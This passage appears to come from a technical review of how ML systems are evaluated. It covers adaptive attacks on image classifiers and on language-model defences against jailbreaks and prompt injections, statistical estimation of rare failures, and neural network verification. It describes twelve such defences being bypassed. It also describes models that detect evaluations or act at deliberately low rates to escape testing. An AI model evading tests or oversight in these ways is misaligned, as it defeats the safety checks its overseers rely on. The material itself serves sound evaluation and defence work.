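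They then adapted the attack to the defence. PGD with 500 steps lowered robust accuracy to 54.0 percent. The rule for combining layers was masking the gradients, so they attacked a copy of the classifier that used a plain average. Testing the resulting images on the real classifier lowered its accuracy to 32.6 percent. Averaging the gradients over random runs lowered it to 27.5 percent, and a different loss with more steps and more averaging lowered it to 11.3 percent. The test used only 100 pictures, but the drop from 61.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

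None of these techniques was new. The developers had also been encouraged to see that when an attack pushed an image towards "cat", the changes looked like a cat to people. Many robust classifiers have this property, but this one was not robust despite having it.

Attack code needs testing as well. In the first version of this evaluation, each stage of the attack applied the size limit to changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the total changes reached ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's developers found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program, which would catch oversized changes whatever their cause.

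### The current leaders

RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for them. AutoAttack supplies the standard result, which is replaced if an adaptive attack finds a lower accuracy. To make AutoAttack more reliable, Croce and colleagues normally accept only classifiers that have generally nonzero gradients, produce output without randomness, and do not run a search of their own before answering.

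The table gives the leaders' results, along with the best ordinary accuracy of any classifier in the comparison by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*.

| Pictures | Limit ε | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

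A conventionally trained classifier on the CIFAR-10 list has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78 percent and a robust accuracy of zero. The first well-known adversarially trained classifier, from 2018, reached a robust accuracy of 44.04 percent. The current leader, from 2024, used 300 million synthetic pictures in training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.

Under AutoAttack, the classifier ranked second on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent, which would put it first, but an adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10 percent. Every robust accuracy on the list is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it. One entry also has a proven lower limit. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent, and its certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which robustness has been proved, is 32.24 percent, so its true robust accuracy is known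 to within 0.4 percentage points. However, its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73 percent.

How much ordinary accuracy a robust classifier loses depends on which conventional classifier it is compared with. The CIFAR-10 leader is 1.1 points behind the conventional classifier on the same list, but 5.8 points behind the best conventional one available. Bunzel compared 184 robust classifiers with conventional ones of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average, depending on the pictures and the kind of limit.

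A classifier that is robust to small pixel changes may not be robust to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. A conventional classifier got 74.4 percent right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Adversarial training helped on average across a wider range of distortions, though.

### Testing the attacks

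*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which compares attacks rather than defences. It runs 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. AttackBench limits every attack to the same total number of network runs and gradient calculations, and keeps the best altered picture the attack finds within that limit.

For each attack and network, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against ε. It then plots the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieved at each ε. An attack's score depends on the area between its own curve and this lowest one, and is 100 percent when the two coincide. AttackBench averages each attack's scores over the networks, which penalises attacks that do well on only a few.

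An attack's results can depend heavily on which software library implements it. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in another. According to Cinà and colleagues, such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Evaluators should therefore report the library, its version and the settings along with the name of the attack.

The lowest curve comes from the attacks themselves, so they could all score well on a network that masks its gradients from all of them. AttackBench can therefore show that an attack is worse than its competitors, but not that the best one finds every failure.

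### Adaptive attacks on language models

Nobody has an attack on language models as dependable as PGD is on image classifiers. Text consists of separate words, and changing one can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a single short passage. Developers have often tested their defences only against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack run with little compute.

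Nasr and colleagues tested 12 such defences against attackers who adapt. They published the study in October 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user.

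The study used four families of attacker. Three were automated: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns from scores how to write better attacks), and a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate attacks. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, kept the developers' tests and added some others. They also checked every successful attack by hand, which matters because automatic judges make mistakes.

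| How the defence works | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for manipulation | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

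Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2 percent for MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also measured rates as low as 1 percent for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used a fixed set of attacks, so the low figures were correct for a much easier test. Knowledge of the defence also helped the search, which succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent with it.

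In a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. An automated attack's failure is therefore weak evidence of safety. Because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, it doesn't show that a typical participant is better than the search.

The defences cannot be ranked by the rates in the table, because the tasks, underlying models and attacks differed. PIGuard's 71 percent might reflect a better detector or an attack less suited to defeating it. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that none of the 12 defences provides the protection its original test suggested.

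*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, holds the task fixed and varies the number of attempts. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another that handles outside material for a user. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses, but the defender treats every round as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of cases in the first round and in 8.3 to 19.0 percent over 15 rounds.

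Some of this increase may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still have a 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The two figures alone can't show how much each effect contributed. But the higher figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to deploy the model, unless something prevents attackers from trying again.

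The benchmark also shows that averages can hide weaknesses. Attacks succeeded 8.3 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 percent against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. These two figures come from few runs, but their 95 percent intervals, 36 to 80 percent and 1 to 30 percent, do not overlap. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

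### How much the attacker may spend

One objection to such tests is that real attackers rarely have a cluster of processors, full knowledge of the defence and hundreds of helpers, so a defence succeeds if it makes attacks require a lot of resources. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) makes a similar case for a malware detector. Square Attack succeeded against the detector only 24.3 percent of the time and needed 2,847 queries on average.

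Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the system and have plenty of computing power, so that a defence doesn't pass just because the test was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but they don't count a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day.

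This reply is convincing when the developer claims that the defence stops attacks, but less so when the claim is only that it makes them harder, because a system that deters casual attackers may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues grant this for detectors, which can block unsophisticated attempts. But a claim that a defence makes attacks harder needs figures, and their study does not measure how little effort it takes to break each defence. An attack that needs 2,847 queries is not necessarily difficult, since a fast service can answer them in minutes.

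An evaluator can settle much of this disagreement by reporting success rates after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 15, 1,000 and 100,000. If the service locks an account after 15 attempts and attackers cannot easily open new accounts, the 15-attempt rate is a fair basis for the decision. If nobody enforces a limit, the evaluator has no good reason to stop at 15.

### Automating the attacker

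Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, which is one reason so many developers rely on standard attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work by giving them the code of defences for image classifiers and asking them to break the defences. The strongest combination of AI agents broke 87 percent of the defences written as exercises, but only 37 percent of those in real research code.

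Results on the exercises poorly predicted results on the real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent of the exercises and 30 percent of the real defences. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones can probably break more.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones in tests on language models. An evaluator who reports that every attack failed should therefore record the date and the attacks used, and repeat the test when stronger attacks appear.

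## Estimating failure rates from random tests

A successful attack proves that some input makes a system fail, but ordinary users might send such an input every day or never. To estimate how often the assistant breaks its rule against sending payments to accounts missing from the user's list, testers draw sessions at random from ordinary use and count the failures.

### When every test passes

Suppose the assistant handles 300 random sessions without a forbidden payment. If its true failure rate is p, it passes one session with probability 1 − p and n independent sessions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 2 percent, the chance of 300 clean sessions would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2 percent, so a rate that high is hard to believe. With a rate of 0.5 percent the chance would be 22 percent, so the result doesn't rule that rate out.

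The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 this is 0.99 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Three thousand sessions without a failure give a limit of 0.1 percent, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

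The 95 percent describes the testing method rather than the assistant. If the true failure rate is above 1 percent, fewer than 5 percent of testers who each run 300 sessions will see no failures. This guarantee no longer holds if testers choose which results to report. At a true rate of 1 percent, a tester who runs ten batches of 300 has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures. Developers who find and fix a failure must also restart the count with new sessions, because the earlier ones tested a different system.

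### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to cases where some tests fail. If k of n tests fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5 percent chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5 percent chance. For 3 failures in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 0.3 percent and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.87 percent. These intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is. Methods that certify classifiers using random noise use the same calculation.

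With no failures, the upper end of this interval is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the interval allows for error on both sides. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit is therefore 1.2 percent with the first formula and 1.0 percent with the second, so testers should state which they used.

Testers can also plan to tolerate a failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, they need 299 tests with no failures, or 473 tests with at most one. They have to choose the plan before they see the results.

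### When the tests are related

These calculations assume independent tests. Test sets for language models often break this assumption because their designers fill a few templates with different names, amounts or phrases. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates with 10 variants each. If the assistant handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the other nine, so they add little information.

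The within-template correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if variants of one template are no more alike in outcome than prompts from different templates, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With m variants per template and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182.

The 1,000 prompts estimate the average failure rate only as precisely as 182 independent prompts would. If all 1,000 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6 percent, not the 0.3 percent that 1,000 independent prompts would give. Writing more variants of each template barely improves precision. With 1,000 variants per template, the 100,000 prompts would still be equivalent to just under 200 independent ones. Writing another 100 templates would double the effective sample size.

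When every prompt passes, testers can't estimate ρ because the results don't vary. They must either take ρ from an earlier test that had failures or assume the worst case and count each template as a single test. With 100 templates, the worst-case assumption gives a limit of 3 percent.

### Many uses and very low rates

If each attempt fails with probability 0.001, 1,000 independent attempts will produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Even tiny failure rates matter at larger scales. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per message could occur thousands of times daily.

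Builders of safety-critical computers faced this problem decades ago, when some systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements prompted their earlier work on the subject. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating such a rate with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

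Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. A record without failures supports only modest predictions. If every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is exactly one half. This is the average of e^(−λt) over all rates, weighted by e^(−λt).

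In the same year, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could establish the reliability of life-critical software. They rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults. They also rejected the appeal to redundancy. Three separately written programs that each failed once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours if their failures were independent, but showing that the programs almost never fail together would take as much testing as before. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled others, which is direct evidence against independence for neural networks.

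According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Making rare failures common

Testers can estimate the rates of somewhat rarer failures with importance sampling, in which they sample from an altered source where failures are common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the assistant makes a forbidden payment with probability 0.0001 per session, so that 500 ordinary sessions would probably contain none. In an altered copy of the assistant the probability is 0.2, and 500 sessions contain about 100 such payments. Each payment is 2,000 times more likely in the altered copy, so it counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The total is about 0.05 failures in 500 sessions, which gives the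 correct rate of 0.0001. In practice testers don't know these overall probabilities, but they can calculate the ratio for each answer from the probabilities that the two models assign to its words.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests and five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than this brute-force sampling.

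That comparison checks only moderately rare answers. For a request with 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.05 to 0.18 percent, and the comparison leaves out requests with none. Angell and colleagues also report much lower probabilities, down to 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 samples cannot confirm. The estimate will also usually be too low if the altered model seldom produces some kind of harmful answer that the original produces. It is correct on average only because an occasional run would include such an answer and give it a very large weight.

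Wording can matter more than sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For the model Phi-4, the estimated risk of one request rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many people ask for the same thing in different words.

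Liu and colleagues avoid the altered model. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by signs of how they will end. They then copy answers in promising groups and drop some from crowded ones. The copies split the original answer's weight, so an answer with weight 0.001 might become ten with weight 0.0001 each. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end badly, and it is correct on average however testers form the groups.

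A method that gives the correct failure rate on average can still be unreliable in a single run. In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 stories each, the most efficient version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 per 100,000, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 per 100,000, larger than the estimate. Ordinary sampling would have needed only about twice as many stories for the same precision. The two rates agree this closely partly by luck, because an average of 40 such runs has a standard error of about 25 percent, and the reference rate is based on just 13 toxic stories in about a million.

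The new method has a clearer advantage when testers later widen their definition of harm. In one such case, reusing samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58 percent too low, while three of the four versions of the new method stayed within about 2 percent of the reference.

### Estimating from a model's internals

Importance sampling needs examples of the failure, so, like an attack, it can fail because nobody finds one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared it with methods that need no examples. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular word fragment when given random inputs. The models always chose the most likely next fragment, so the randomness came only from the input.

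They used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as snippets of Python code or Spanish. For each combination, they ran 4.3 billion inputs to find fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

The better internals-based method splits the numbers in the model's final layer into two parts and combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts vary independently. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual in 1 percent of runs. The method then estimates one failure in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 percent if the parts always become unusual together.

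Importance sampling had the smaller errors overall. Wu and Hilton still see promise in using a model's internals, and give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Their scoring also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed this adjustment and added a method that estimates the probability of failure in stages. If one in ten sampled internal states passes the threshold at each of six successive stages, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

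On the same small models, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, and the recombination method tended to overestimate. The staged method was less biased, but its errors varied more between outputs. It did better on most model sizes when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while recombination did better when underestimates counted much more. The choice of method therefore depends on how much worse an underestimate would be. Parulekar and Liu do not treat any of these estimates as guaranteed limits, and nobody has tested their findings on models of modern size.

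### Extrapolating to deployment

A developer may care more about the highest risk among the next 100,000 queries than about the risk of a single query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that maximum risk from a much smaller test. They measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate the trend.

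The trend is a power law in the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of e⁻⁸, or 0.03 percent, and one in 1,000 reaches e⁻⁶, or 0.25 percent. The 8 has shrunk by a quarter for a tenfold increase in queries. If this continues, it shrinks to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000, where the riskiest query would produce the behaviour about 3.4 percent of the time. When each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

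1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Many small risks can therefore add up to a large one even if no single query is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecast of the largest risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed risks. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute but leaves out the probability of other harmful answers.

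Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the risk of any harmful answer, then used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but they covered little more than twice as many queries as they were based on. The split was also random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, though never by more than a factor of a thousand.

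### When tests differ from ordinary use

All these estimates apply only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Suppose the payment assistant passes 3,000 short sessions, which gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its failure rate in short sessions, but 10 percent of real sessions are long. The tests put no limit on failures in long sessions, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10 percent. More short sessions would hardly change this. If the assistant also passed 300 long sessions, the figure would fall to about 0.2 percent, with roughly 90 percent confidence that the limits for short and long sessions both hold.

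Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

A language model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even three million tests without a failure put no upper limit on its failure rate in use.

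Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a source broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe with rare-event methods. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model could not meet it by accident. The approach would also require accurate estimates of extremely small probabilities, which researchers have so far attempted in this setting only on very small models.

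A model could also evade testing without recognising that it is being tested, by taking an action rarely enough that the tests miss it. Serrano, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* that some frontier models can deliberately take an action at very low rates. If a model took an action at a rate of one in 10,000, a set of 300 random tests would miss it 97 percent of the time, but it would almost certainly occur at least once in 100,000 uses.

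## Proving that a network satisfies a property

A verifier can find rare failures that random tests might miss, or prove that there are none, because it calculates with the whole set of allowed inputs at once. Some proofs take less than a second, but others never finish, depending on the network, its training and the set of inputs.

### From question to answer

A verifier needs two files. One contains the network, usually in ONNX, a standard format that lists the network's operations and weights. The other uses the specification language VNN-LIB to state the conditions that a counterexample to the property would have to meet.

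The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and its output is the margin

m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs. The property is that the margin m(x) is positive for every x between −1 and 1, so the VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, an x in that range with m(x) ≤ 0.

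When x is below 0, both units output 0 and the margin is 0.6. As x rises from 0 to 0.5, the first unit lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.1. Above 0.5 the second unit rises as fast as the first, so the margin stays at 0.1 and the property holds. Larger networks have far too many cases to list like this, so most verifiers proceed as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample with an attack such as projected gradient descent. If the attack finds one, the answer is "violated".
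2. Otherwise, calculate a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the set. If this lower bound is positive, the answer is "proved".
3. If the bound is not positive, split the set into parts and repeat the process on each. The answer is "proved" once every part has a positive bound.
4. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

In the example, an attack that starts at x = 0.2 moves right, because the margin falls in that direction, and stops where the margin is 0.1. This result doesn't prove the property, but it would have refuted a property that required a margin above 0.2.

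A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete. A verifier that stops after step 2 can be sound but is incomplete. Splitting can make it complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding errors and bugs can still produce wrong verdicts.

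Some tools are unsound by design. SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, samples a network's outputs and searches for their extremes. If those extremes satisfy a property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer, quoted by Kaulen and colleagues, describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a weighted sum, and standard methods quickly find its minimum. The example has two units and so four patterns of states. One pattern is impossible because the second unit cannot be on while the first is off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns.

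Katz and colleagues gave strong reason to doubt that any method can always avoid searching through the patterns. In their 2017 paper on Reluplex, they proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can check a counterexample by running the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody knows of one.

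The proof translates a known NP-complete problem into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can evaluate the clause "a or b or c" as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. The network also has to exclude values between 0 and 1, such as a half-true 0.5. It can do this by computing ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The property is written so that a counterexample is an input that makes every clause 1 and every one of these checks 0. Such an input exists only if the clauses have a solution, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

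NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many large instances are easy to solve. One competition benchmark consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. In 2025, three tools solved all 100. A fourth, PyRAT, found a solution to each of the 50 solvable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable.

Reluplex started the current line of exact verifiers. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and solves the linear part, then repairs the units whose outputs don't match their inputs. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing. Ladner and colleagues note that the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu tasks within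 the limit of 116 seconds per task.

### Bounding the margin

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval propagation, which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network one operation at a time. In the example, x runs from −1 to 1, so the first unit's output runs from 0 to 1. The second unit's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so its output runs from 0 to 0.5. The lowest margin these ranges allow is

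0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4,

and the proof fails although the property is true.

The bound is too low because intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x. The first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so these outputs can't occur together. In a deep network, every layer can add more impossible combinations like this one, and the intervals become much too wide.

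A method called CROWN keeps track of the inputs by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that lie above or below it. The first unit lowers the margin, so it needs an upper limit. On the range from −1 to 1, the line (x + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(x). The second unit raises the margin, so it needs a lower limit, and the line α(x − 0.5) works for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together they give

m(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + α(x − 0.5) = 0.1 − 0.5α + (α − 0.5)x.

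The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. For α = 0 that value is −0.4, for α = 0.5 it is −0.15 and for α = 1 it is −0.9.

CROWN's usual rule sets the slope to 0 when more of the unit's input range is negative than positive, as it is here. The resulting bound is no better than the interval bound. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. At a slope of α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound reaches −0.15, the highest these lines can give, but the proof still fails. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound is still valid if the adjustment stops early, though it may be weaker.

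In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing each layer's outputs with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer's outputs, until only the network's inputs remain. These bounds depend on the range of each unit's input, which CROWN gets by bounding the earlier layers first. A unit is stable if its input cannot change sign anywhere in the set. A single line describes a stable unit exactly, so the looseness comes from the unstable units.

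### Splitting the problem

Splitting the example at x = 0 makes the first unit stable in both halves. From −1 to 0 both units are off, and the margin is exactly 0.6. From 0 to 1 the first unit's output is x, and only the second unit is unstable. With a slope of 1 for its lower limit, the bound is

0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the verifier has proved the property.

This method is called branch and bound. It also works with interval bounds, but less efficiently. If the verifier keeps halving every part that fails, it needs ten parts to prove the property with interval bounds and two with linear bounds. Linear bounds take more computation per part, but usually less in total because they need fewer parts.

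Verifiers can split either the range of an input or the state of a unit. In the example, the two are the same because the first unit's input is x. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. A small colour picture has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² parts, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split unstable units instead. Each split adds a condition, such as "this unit's input is negative". The β-CROWN method adds these conditions to the linear bounds using further adjustable numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many parts at once.

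### Mixed-integer and SMT solving

Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable unit a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For the first unit of the example, with output a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ d and a ≤ x + 1 − d.

Setting d = 1 forces a = x, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. The solver first allows d to be a fraction, which makes the problem easy but less exact. In the example, this relaxed problem has a minimum of −0.15, the same as the best linear bound. The solver then tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately, so it also uses branch and bound.

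General-purpose solvers find the exact minimum of each relaxed problem, which becomes slow for large networks. Bound propagation approximates this minimum faster and processes many parts at once. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the methods above, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. It has also adopted cutting planes from mixed-integer programming. These are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but some solutions of the relaxed problem do not. In the example, the first unit's output never exceeds the second's by more than 0.5. Adding this inequality raises the bound to 0.1 without any splitting.

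SMT solvers, such as Reluplex and NeuralSAT, combine logical search with arithmetic. NeuralSAT learns from dead ends in its search. For example, if it finds that no counterexample has one particular unit on and another off, it records this and skips every later branch with that combination. It uses bounds on the network to detect dead ends, so SMT solving now overlaps with bound-based verification.

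### The yearly competition

In VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. The time limits for the tasks in a benchmark may total at most six hours. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one but fewer than half do. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportionate share, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counts as much as one with 1,080.

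The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, scoring 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT came second with 1,382 proofs and 1,055 counterexamples. The winner left 124 of the track's 2,699 tasks undecided, all of them on image classifiers. The overall success rate of 95 percent somewhat overstates what the field can do, since 1,080 of the tasks came from the safeNLP benchmark, which uses tiny sentence classifiers.

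Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation on GPUs, combined with branch and bound. Other tools are still useful, however. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a comparison of neural network verifiers, found that the top performers complement each other. In the 2022 competition, for example, two tools were competitive on the same category of networks, yet each solved many tasks the other could not.

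The July 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the regular track. Vibecheck, a new tool, was close behind with 1,947 and 1,161. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in that track. The yearly totals are not comparable because the benchmarks changed, but on one benchmark that stayed, which uses two CIFAR-100 classifiers, the winner settled 160 of 200 tasks, up from 129.

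A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Part of this gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and on fewer benchmarks, and because some benchmark designers had removed the tasks that CROWN alone could prove. Still, a simple attack evidently finds most of the counterexamples that any entry finds, while most proofs take considerably more work.

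### How large a network can be
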